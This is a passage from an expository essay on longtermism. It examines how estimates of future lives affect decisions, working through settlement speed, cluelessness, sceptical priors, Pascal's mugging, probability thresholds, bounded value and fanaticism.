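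The figures in the table hold only if the worlds the action saves are as likely to be safe afterwards as any other world in which humanity survives. They might be less likely, because a civilisation that survives its first thousand years only because of a little extra research could be unusually prone to accidents. If saved worlds were 50 times less likely than others to reach the low rate, the figure of 47 would fall below one and the health programme would again be the better choice. With a lead of 160 billion, the action could still do better even if saved worlds were far less likely than that to reach the low rate. But that lead depends on a one-in-a-trillion possibility, and people disagree about whether such possibilities should guide decisions.

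### Slower settlement

Thorstad accepts most of Tarsney's model but thinks its settlers move too fast. People tend to migrate when their home becomes crowded and opportunities shrink, so settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet at once. He supposes that a colony takes a thousand years to fill up and then sends people to the next star, about five light years away. Settlement would then spread at an average of 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's figure.

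Settlers at a twentieth of the speed have reached an 8,000th of the volume at any given time. Because the value depends on the fourth power of the rate, the break-even rate falls by only the fourth root of 8,000, or a little over nine. Thorstad puts the new threshold at 0.0000145 per year, about 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's old threshold, the health programme is now about 4,700 times better. (Thorstad says 500 times, but the formula doesn't give that.)

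In the row with settlement and a low rate, slower settlement also cuts the expected value of preventing extinction from 47 health programmes to about 0.04 of one. But anyone with more than about a 2% credence in Tarsney's speed still gets a value above one. If digital minds are included, preventing extinction remains more than 100 million times better than the health programme even at the slower speed. Thorstad's change therefore matters to someone who is sure settlement would be slow and doubts digital minds, but hardly matters to someone who takes the digital scenario seriously.

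### When an action may help or harm

Tarsney assumes that the research makes survival more likely. But research on dangerous viruses might produce a vaccine or cause a lab leak, and many attempts to help the far future could also backfire. When we don't know whether an action will help or harm, a larger future makes the decision harder.

Suppose a programme saves 1,000 people now and also changes humanity's chance of survival. Reasonable estimates of the average change range from −10^-12 to +10^-12.

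| Future lives | Range of the long-term effect | Range of the total, including 1,000 lives now |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | −0.1 to +0.1 | about 1,000 |
| 10^14 | −100 to +100 | 900 to 1,100 |
| 10^18 | −1 million to +1 million | −999,000 to +1,001,000 |
| 10^24 | −1 trillion to +1 trillion | about −1 trillion to +1 trillion |

If there are 10^14 future lives, the programme is good at every value in the range. Above 10^15 lives, it might do more harm than good. So Bostrom's remark that all that matters is that the numbers are huge holds only when we know whether an action helps or harms.

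One response is to choose a best guess within the range. If the change is either +10^-12 or −10^-12 and you think help is 51% likely, the average change is 2 × 10^-14, which means 20 billion added lives if the future holds 10^24. If you think help is 49% likely, the result is an average loss of 20 billion lives. A shift of two percentage points in a judgement based on little evidence therefore turns the programme from one of the best things anyone could do into one of the worst. If you consider help and harm exactly equally likely, the long-term effects cancel, and the reason to support the programme is the 1,000 people it saves now.

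We may also not know whether survival itself has positive or negative value. Tarsney suggests that a civilisation could last for a very long time but wander between good and bad institutions or moral values. Saving it would then have a lasting effect with an expected value near zero. He doubts this because it would be a strange coincidence for the good and bad periods to balance almost exactly. That is a fair reply to the claim that the value is zero, but it leaves open whether the value is slightly positive or slightly negative, and multiplying a slightly negative value by 10^24 still gives an enormous loss.

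### Cluelessness

Philosophers call these difficulties cluelessness. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) sets out the problem. The unknown consequences of our actions are unlikely to cancel out neatly and probably matter more than the ones we can assess, so it is unclear how anyone can judge one action to be better than another.

Much of the recent debate starts from Greaves's *Cluelessness*, which separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one. In the easy version, you help an old woman across the road. This delays a few people by a few seconds, so some of them later conceive different children, and everything those children do follows from your choice. There is no reason why such effects should fade over time, and they don't tend to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be a step up or a step down, the typical distance from the starting point after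 n steps grows in proportion to the square root of n.

Greaves argues that this needn't trouble anyone who acts on expected values. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help does. The expected long-term effects are therefore zero, even though the actual effects are probably large.

Her argument needs a principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will pick a book of a single colour from a shelf. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must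 be right, and that the matching stories about the old woman clearly fall under it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between the two versions of the problem and concludes that cluelessness is more serious than she believes.

In the hard version, there are definite reasons to expect both long-term benefits and long-term harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, both because they grow up to have children of their own and because lower child mortality affects how many children parents choose to have. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Outside funding might also weaken a government's efforts to provide health care. The arguments on each side differ in content, so we can't pair them off as we did with the stories about the dictator.

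Greaves explores the idea that in such cases we should have imprecise credences. Instead of a single best guess, a person then has the set of all probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Different actions may be best under different functions. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better under every function in the set. On a strict rule, it is permissible only if no alternative is better under any of them, which can leave a person with no permissible choice. Greaves leaves open whether we should accept imprecise credences or settle on precise ones.

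*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2020) argues that under the liberal rule, which it calls the maximality rule, many priorities that effective altruists recommend are hard to defend. Its example compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children. A summary of the paper in a series on Global Priorities Institute work puts the cost at about $5,000 to save a child's life and $7,500 to grant a wish. If the long-term effects of saving lives could be hugely good or hugely bad, some functions in the set will rank Make-A-Wish higher, and the rule permits giving to either, even though the Against Malaria Foundation seems the obvious choice.

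Many readers will think this conclusion is reason enough to reject one of the premises, though it is hard to say which one. A person can avoid the conclusion by always acting on a best guess, but DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that we should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another.

Unawareness adds to the uncertainty, because the most important consideration may be one that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea of what science would do for humanity. Thorstad lists three important factors that earlier estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk overlooked, and infers that there are probably others. So even people who understand a danger well could be badly wrong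 about the value of preventing it.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can add a catch-all possibility to our calculations, covering everything we haven't thought of. Discovering what it contains might change our decision, as any new information might, but it can still be rational to act on what we know now. They add that their argument needs only one good option, so it doesn't matter if we have missed better ones. But we still have to assign the catch-all possibility an expected value, and the medieval example suggests that people can easily get its sign wrong.

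They reply to the hard version of cluelessness by arguing that the direction of some actions' effects is clear enough. Work designed to prevent a catastrophe is more likely to prevent one than to cause one, and they think it would be too pessimistic to deny this. They admit that the exact probabilities are somewhat arbitrary, but they think the credences that would defeat their case are unreasonable. They also think, less confidently, that no reasonable set of imprecise credences would include a credence function that pessimistic. The argument is fairly convincing for asteroid detection, because it is hard to see how a telescope could make extinction more likely. It is weaker for changing values or speeding up growth, where the risk of doing harm is part of the original puzzle.

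Another worry is ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds. It seems to favor bednets, whose near-term benefits are well measured, over preventing extinction, whose effects are highly uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, rather than in the difference their own action makes. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. A second bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black has unknown odds on its own, but taking it removes all your uncertainty, because you then win $100 either way. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes humanity's prospects more ambiguous. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though some philosophers disagree.

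### Preventing extinction or promoting space settlement

Even when the direction of each effect is known, which of two long-term projects is better can depend on how many future lives there will be. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers ahead, and that if it does, 10^14 people will live on Earth and humanity will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling space. The same money could add one in a million to the chance of survival, or one in 100 million to the chance that a surviving humanity settles space.

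| Lives in space if settlement happens | Lives added by preventing extinction | Lives added by promoting settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^8 | 8 × 10^6 |
| 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 10^27 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^18 |

Preventing extinction is the better project if space would hold fewer than about 1.4 × 10^16 lives, and promoting settlement is better if it would hold more. But promoting settlement is never more than eight times as good, because preventing extinction also preserves the chance of reaching space. Someone who is unsure whether space could hold 10^18 lives or 10^27 can therefore ignore the difference. They would do better to study whether a surviving humanity is likely to settle space anyway. If the chance of that were 10% instead of 1 in 1,000, preventing extinction would be better however many lives space could hold.

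### Improving the future or making sure there is one

When a permanent improvement and a cut in extinction risk each multiply the value of the whole future, the number of future lives cancels out of the comparison. The number does matter when one change lasts longer than the other. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, and more likely to happen later even if we fail to achieve them now.

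Suppose that while a reform lasts, it does a hundredth as much good each year as preventing extinction, and that the same money is a million times more likely to achieve it. Each year, later events have a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasing the reform and a 1 in 100,000 chance of erasing the effect of preventing extinction, so that effect lasts 100 times as long on average. If the population stays constant, the longer duration makes preventing extinction worth 100 times as much, and the reform is still 100 times better. If humanity spreads through space as in Tarsney's model, the longer duration makes preventing extinction worth about 100 million times as much, because its effect lasts into the period when most people live. Preventing extinction is then about 10,000 times better than the reform.

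Uncertainty about the quality of future lives can reverse this. If people on Earth will have good lives but a future of 10^24 digital minds is as likely to be terrible as wonderful, the digital future adds nothing to the expected value of survival. Making that future more likely to go well would still be enormously valuable. A person who holds these beliefs should work on survival if they expect humanity to stay on Earth, and on improving the quality of future lives if they think the digital future is a realistic possibility.

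Greaves and MacAskill point out that improving the future also appeals to people who don't regard extinction as a loss of future lives. The number of future lives matters to these people as long as those lives will exist whether or not anyone acts. Improving the future remains worthwhile even if the future is bad on balance, since making it less bad is an improvement.

### What should people alive now give up?

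People alive today bear the burden of helping the far future, so the size of the future affects how much we can reasonably ask of them. Suppose that a policy harms present people as much as the loss of ten million lives would, and raises the chance of survival by one in a million. On total utilitarianism, the benefit equals the harm if survival would lead to 10^13 future lives. At 10^11, the harm is a hundred times the benefit, and at 10^14 the benefit is ten times the harm. At 10^24, the same reasoning would justify the loss of a billion lives for an increase of just over 10^-15 in the chance of survival.

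Greaves and MacAskill don't accept that last step. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose one of the best options if it requires only comparatively minor sacrifices and breaks no serious moral constraint. They doubt that good long-term consequences could have justified the Terror in the French Revolution, partly because there was probably some other way to achieve a liberal democracy. They allow that there may be a limit to how much morality can demand, but think rich societies are nowhere near it. On their view, a larger future strengthens the case for giving money or changing careers, but doesn't permit atrocities.

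Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to many people can together outweigh a large loss to one. Greaves and MacAskill object that a soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any particular civilian's prospects, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that this example may not settle the matter, because the soldier wasn't giving up a chance to save many identified people.

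The size of the future can also decide the choice for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose you give 99% credence to a person-affecting view and 1% to total utilitarianism, and must choose between saving 100,000 people now and raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 of them on average, which counts on either view. With 10^11 future lives, it also adds 100,000 lives that only total utilitarianism counts, or 1,000 after weighting by your credence. The total is 9,000, so saving people now is better. With 10^14 future lives, the weighted gain is a million, and preventing extinction is better. Tarsney notes that with an astronomical future, even a very small credence in total utilitarianism would dominate such a calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether we should average over moral theories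 like this, and someone who follows the theory they find most likely would save the 100,000 people whatever the size of the future.

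## Should a small chance of an enormous value decide what we do?

In Tarsney's comparison, preventing extinction could be worth 160 billion health programmes, but that figure came from possibilities with a joint probability of one in a trillion. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough value, however small, is better than a certain modest value. Greaves and MacAskill think objections to fanaticism are among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism, according to a summary of a Global Priorities Institute paper. Someone who rejects a conclusion like Tarsney's can argue that the estimate is too unreliable to take at face value, that such small probabilities should be ignored, or that there is a limit to how good any future can be.

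### Discounting unreliable estimates

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, even when no estimate is biased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses it expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 100 such options, the highest estimate will be about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. It matters a great deal for estimates of future lives, which can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

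Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", starts from a prior, which is what you believed about options of this kind before you saw the estimate, and moves towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after theirs also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the spread of the options helps to set the prior. This works well for a long list of investments or medical treatments, but no such list exists for completed futures.

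Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same reasoning to philanthropy in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His argument is closely related to the optimizer's curse, although, as the website Coverage Critic (2019) points out, he didn't mention it. One of his examples compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site adjusts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

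For charities, Karnofsky replaces the number of reviews with a measure of error. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation a, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation b, the adjusted estimate is:

(m/a² + x/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. To apply it to powers of ten, let a typical good way to spend $100 have a value of 10^0, or 1. Suppose someone estimates that an unusual project is worth 10^20, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. If the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the adjusted exponent is (20/25) / (1 + 1/25), or about 0.8, and the estimate falls from 10^20 to about 6. If the prior also has a standard deviation of five, the adjusted exponent is 10, and the estimate falls only to 10^10.

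| Deviation of the prior, in powers of ten | Chance the prior gives to 10^20 or more | Median after adjustment | Mean after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10^89 | 6 | 75 |
| 2 | 8 in 10^24 | 570 | 5 million |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^24 |

The last column gives the expected value. With the widest prior, it is higher than the original estimate of 10^20 because a lognormal prior with a deviation of five already has a mean of about 6 × 10^28, which the estimate lowers. Bayesian adjustment therefore overrides an astronomical estimate only if the prior had almost ruled out astronomical values. The main disagreement is over how thick the prior's upper tail should be, which the formula doesn't determine.

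Karnofsky's own example has a very thin tail. He assumes that value itself, not its logarithm, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action has a value of X, with an error that is also X. The formula gives X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 gives an estimate of about 0.1, and a claim of a million gives about a millionth. Once X is above 1, larger claims give smaller estimates. Karnofsky argues that people who assume a 99.99% chance that such a claim is worthless are still not sceptical enough.

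This prior makes large values almost impossible to discover. A value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10^22 times less likely than one at the centre. The prior is also supposed to come from life experience, but nobody has lived long enough to see whether any action has effects lasting a million years. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution is right for cases like these. Karnofsky himself trusts his intuitions more than the formula, and thinks people usually can't put reasonable numbers on their priors.

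Agreement between independent lines of evidence can overcome a sceptical prior. Twenty-five independent estimates of 10^20, each with an error of five orders of magnitude, have a combined error of one order of magnitude. With the narrowest prior in the table, they would raise the adjusted median from 6 to 10^10. But the published estimates of future lives are far from independent. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce Newberry's figures, including one of his mistakes, and many writers start from Bostrom's.

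Shrinking an estimate towards a sceptical prior can also count some scepticism twice. An estimate of 10^14 expected lives that comes from a 0.1% chance of 10^17, for example, already includes a good deal of scepticism. The 0.1% may still be too high. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from Reflective Altruism, objects to the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which a writer responds to a challenged claim by giving it a probability such as 1%, without significant new evidence. The objection is fair, but rejecting 1% as unsupported doesn't show that the probability is one in a billion.

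### How likely is anyone to affect so many people?

Robin Hanson suggested a prior that depends on the number of people at stake. Out of N people, only a few can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so before looking at any evidence, you should put your chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in N. As the EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* explains, if there is about a 1 in 10^n chance that someone can affect 10^n people, increasing n doesn't increase the expected number of people affected.

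In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those people is around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. He argues that looking around the room provides enough evidence, because almost none of the 10^80 later lives would include the experience of living on Earth today.

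His reply works against the possibility that you are one of the later people, but it doesn't show that those people will ever exist. You would see the same room if humanity died out soon, so a factor of about 10^69 still counts against a large future. This is the doomsday argument again, and the same replies apply.

For even larger numbers, the penalty makes us reject well-supported claims. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create 10^(10^100) people. The physicist rejects the equations because the prior probability of being able to affect so many people is too low for any possible evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky calls his own proposal weak, but he still thinks some such penalty is necessary, alongside a penalty for complicated hypotheses,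 because otherwise expected values may not add up to any definite number.

### Pascal's mugging

Those worries come from a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3^^^^3 people, using magic powers from outside the simulation we live in. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. A common way to set priors is to halve the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. But a short description can name a number so large that the penalty for the description's length comes nowhere near offsetting it. However small a probability you would ordinarily give the threat, the expected number of deaths is astronomical, so it seems you should pay.

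*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains money worth one happy day. The mugger first promises to bring back 2,000 times the money, but Pascal replies that the larger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will get them. The offer is therefore worth 100 days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

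Pascal could have avoided the loss by remembering his earlier reply that a larger promise is worth no more than a smaller one if the chance of delivery falls as fast as the promise grows. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says he would put the chance of a stranger having such powers below 1 in 10^18, which makes Bostrom's offer worth less than the day Pascal would give up for it. He thinks the original puzzle needs numbers like 10^(10^100), far beyond anything in this universe. Estimates such as 10^58 are small enough for ordinary evidence to deal with.

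The problem also arises with smaller numbers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint of beer. He doesn't claim any magic powers, and appeals instead to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. With 10^58 lives at stake, a 10^-57 chance that buying the beer saves humanity would be worth ten lives. Pascal could reply that buying it might just as easily doom humanity, but the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal.

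### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to justify keeping the wallet is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites the philosopher Bradley Monton as a defender of this rule. D'Alembert and Buffon made similar proposals in the eighteenth century. The rule matches how people behave when they cross a road or ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite. It also stops anyone from winning an argument just by naming a larger number.

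Some estimates of the number of future lives remain enormous even when a threshold excludes the least likely outcomes. In the earlier illustration with a median of 10^56 lives and no physical limit, the mean was about 10^81. Ignoring the largest outcomes, up to a combined probability of one in a billion, still leaves a mean of about 10^75, and ignoring the top thousandth leaves about 10^67. A threshold matters more for Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18, which can come from a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the Solar System. With a threshold of one in a million, only lives on Earth would count, and the estimate would fall to around 10^14.

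If we ignore risks whose probability is below some threshold, our decision can depend on how we divide a risk into parts. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1 million, and engineered diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity this century. If there are 10,000 possible diseases, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, we would ignore every one of them, even though their combined risk is 1,000 times the threshold. We could add up the chances of similar outcomes before applying the threshold, but then we need a rule for deciding which outcomes are similar enough.

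Actions raise the same difficulty. If a million donors can each reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, together they can reduce it by one percentage point. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million will see no reason to give. If they all reason this way, they will pass up something nearly everyone would consider worth doing.

It is also unclear which probability has to pass the threshold. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival without a donation and an 80.000001% chance with it. Neither chance is tiny, so if the threshold applies to outcomes, the difference still counts. If it applies to the chance that the donation makes the difference, the donation counts for nothing. By that test, each $100 spent on the asteroid survey was worthless too. (Whether the danger from AI involves probabilities this small is a separate question.)

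Nicholas Smith has proposed a more flexible threshold. On one reading, which Wilkinson says Smith prefers, the threshold is always lower than the probability of the least likely outcome when there are finitely many outcomes. The rule then ignores none of them, but it also no longer excludes fanaticism.

### Putting a ceiling on value

We can put a ceiling on value without changing the probabilities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, describes a version of total utilitarianism in which value always rises with total welfare but never passes a limit. To show the view's appeal, it imagines a society of a hundred billion people who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. Most of us would not accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If additional people always added value at the same rate, a large enough future would make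 that gamble worthwhile.

For example, suppose the value of a future with N good lives is N/(N + 10^15), which has a ceiling of 1. While N is far below 10^15, each extra life adds nearly the same value. As N grows beyond that, each extra life adds less and less.

| Lives | Share of the highest possible value |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | 9% |
| 10^15 | 50% |
| 10^16 | 91% |
| 10^24 | 99.9999999% |
| 10^58 | almost exactly 100% |

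With the ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of 10^58 lives is worth one millionth of the highest possible value, about the same as a billion lives for certain. Without the ceiling, it would be worth 10^52 lives. The ceiling therefore makes it unimportant whether the future could hold 10^24 lives or 10^58.

Survival can still matter enormously. If surviving would bring humanity close to the ceiling, raising the chance of survival by 10^-8 is worth about ten million lives. But that figure depends on the formula's ceiling of 10^15, which nobody can measure. If the ceiling were so low that humanity had almost reached it already, we would lose most of the reason to care about a larger future. If it were very high, the largest scenarios would again have a strong influence on the decision. Using a ceiling in effect replaces uncertainty about the number of lives with uncertainty about how much each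 additional life matters.

Another problem with a ceiling on value is that the value of our actions can depend on people we will never affect. If ancient societies or distant civilisations already contained a vast number of happy lives, the universe's total value may be close to the ceiling, and additional lives here may add almost nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that such facts should affect what we ought to do today. It adds that in a very large universe, a view with a ceiling may rank actions much as an ordinary total view does, because anything we can do changes the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

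Whether a large universe restores the influence of the largest scenarios depends on how quickly value approaches its ceiling. With the formula above and nobody else in the universe, adding 10^24 lives is only 11 times as good as adding 10^14. If there are already 10^30 happy lives elsewhere, it is 10^10 times as good, just as if there were no ceiling. But the paper's example is tanh, which approaches its limit much faster. If value is tanh(N/10^15), adding 10^24 lives is about 10 times as good as adding 10^14 with nobody else in the universe, and between 5 and 6 times as good with the other 10^30 lives.

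Bad futures are harder to fit into this view. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even if a paradise ten times as large isn't ten times as good. If value has a ceiling but no floor, the largest bad futures can still dominate decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and that using them all to create suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as a happy society near the ceiling would be good. Even a chance of slightly more than one in 10^22 of such a future would make humanity's survival bad on average. A floor would avoid this conclusion, but it would also imply that making an enormous hell far larger hardly makes it worse.

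A ceiling can also require us to choose something that is worse for everyone in expectation. Suppose 10^15 people can either have one unit of welfare each for certain, or face a single coin toss that gives all of them three units or none. The coin toss gives each person 1.5 units on average, so it is better for everyone in expectation. But if we apply the formula above to total welfare, the certain option has a value of 0.5, while the coin toss has an average value of 0.375. Supporters of a ceiling might accept this as reasonable caution about everyone losing at once, but they can't justify it by saying that it improves anyone's prospects.

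### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why none of these problems has an easy solution. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% probability of giving you ten years. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

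| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 10^6 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 20,712 | 10^20,712 | 1 in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks good, since it gives ten times as many years for a slight increase in risk. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky options must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, implying that we should give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be timid, implying that sometimes no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may imply that each ticket is better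 than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Someone with those preferences might pay a small fee for every trade, then pay again to swap the last ticket for the first, and end up with their original ticket and less money.

The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two features. It would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

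A ceiling on value makes you timid. If the value of Y years is Y/(Y + 1,000), you should make six trades and keep a 99.4% chance of a million years. You would then turn down ten million years, or any larger number, if the chance were a tenth of a percent lower. Many people would be happy to stop there, because a million years seems more than enough for one person. It is harder to feel the same about a million separate people, because each of them would lose a whole life.

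A threshold also makes you timid, but only after many more trades. If you ignore probabilities below one in a billion and otherwise maximize the expected number of years, you make 20,712 trades and reject the next one. By then you have only a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving the night, so the threshold hasn't stopped you from accepting almost certain death. You would stop sooner with a higher threshold, but Beckstead and Thomas note that there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities.

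Karnofsky's method doesn't help with this puzzle, because it is a method for deciding how likely something is, and the puzzle's probabilities are given. But in practice nobody offers us tickets with guaranteed probabilities, and distrust of a claimed probability may be the best reason to reject a particular offer.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on research into positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and the same would be true if the number of minds were finite but large enough.

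He thinks our distaste for this conclusion is weak evidence against it, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings give us reason to distrust intuitions about the difference between 10^-6 and 10^-12. But they don't show which way the intuitions are wrong, since someone who can't tell small probabilities apart may be too willing to gamble or too cautious.

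Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern what we must accept if we reject fanaticism. One is that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can reverse a choice. Suppose N lives have a value of N/(N + 10^15), which never reaches 1. Then a 10% chance of 20 lives is better than one life for certain, but a 10% chance of 2 × 10^17 lives is much worse than 10^16 for certain, although the odds and the ratio of the payoffs are the same. Wilkinson argues that the alternative is to let arbitrarily small differences in probability have an absurd influence on the ranking.

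Another consequence is that what we ought to do can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though we can't affect them. Wilkinson adds a further problem, which he calls the Indology Objection. You might know that you would prefer the risky option whatever you learned about some remote civilisation, but still not prefer it now. It seems irrational to wait for information that you already know won't change the answer.

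Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither of the last two arguments persuasive. One relies on the principle that unaffected people shouldn't influence a choice, and the other on the principle that you should already prefer what you know you would prefer after learning more. Both principles conflict with fanaticism when stated in full generality. More restricted versions support it, so the arguments depend on which restrictions are reasonable. Russell considers all the consistent views very strange.

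Suppose a St Petersburg gamble saves 2 lives with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number, which is therefore infinite, but the number of lives actually saved will always be finite. If you hold a ticket, you know that once you learn the result, you will want to exchange it for a new ticket, whose expected value is still infinite. Yet before the draw, the two tickets are equally good. So a fanatic who follows expected value doesn't prefer the new ticket before the draw, despite knowing that they will prefer it after learning the result, whatever the result is.

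Beckstead and Thomas think people underestimate other problems with recklessness. It ranks any chance of infinite value above the certainty of any finite value. They also argue that if we average over theories of value, anyone with any credence at all in a reckless theory must act recklessly. If a person were 99% confident that value has a ceiling, the other 1% of their credence would still determine their choices about the largest gambles.

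The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends refusing the whole choice. It argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that we can sometimes ignore its answer without being irrational. This is a sensible response to a devil offering 10^50,000 years of life. It is less useful for deciding whether to spend $250 billion on preventing pandemics, because we would need to know whether 10^14 future lives is large enough to break the tool.

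### Before a large expected number should persuade anyone

The physicist Adrian Kent has argued on both sides of this kind of question. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he recalls criticizing assessments of the risk that a particle collider would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could start a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. The assessments put the probability at no more than 2 × 10^-5. Kent pointed out that this was hardly reassuring, because it allowed an expected loss of about 10^5 people alive today. Including future lives raised the upper limit on the expected loss to very roughly 10^13 lives.

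These are upper limits on the expected loss, not estimates of it. If about 5 × 10^17 lives were at stake and the real probability was 10^-20, the expected loss would be 0.005 lives. Kent's calculation shows that the physicists hadn't proved the experiment safe enough, which was his point. It doesn't show that the expected loss is even one life, so treating 10^13 as the expected number of deaths would be a serious mistake.

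Kent now warns against being too easily persuaded by limits on the expected number of lives. He says we first need to be confident about a lower bound on the probability p, an upper bound on the impact I, and a survey of other hypotheses for which p × I is as large or larger. The lower bound on p matters because a danger that nobody has ruled out may still have a probability close to zero. The upper bound on I prevents someone from winning the argument by imagining a larger impact. To show that p × I is large enough to act on, we also need a lower bound on I, because Kent's two bounds don't establish how large the product is.

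Surveying rival hypotheses is the hardest part, because money spent on one danger isn't available for another. The hypothesis that an experiment would destroy humanity may have rivals, such as the hypothesis that cancelling it would prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity. If we examine only the first, we may mistake its large p × I for a reason to act, when there are many such large values both for and against acting.

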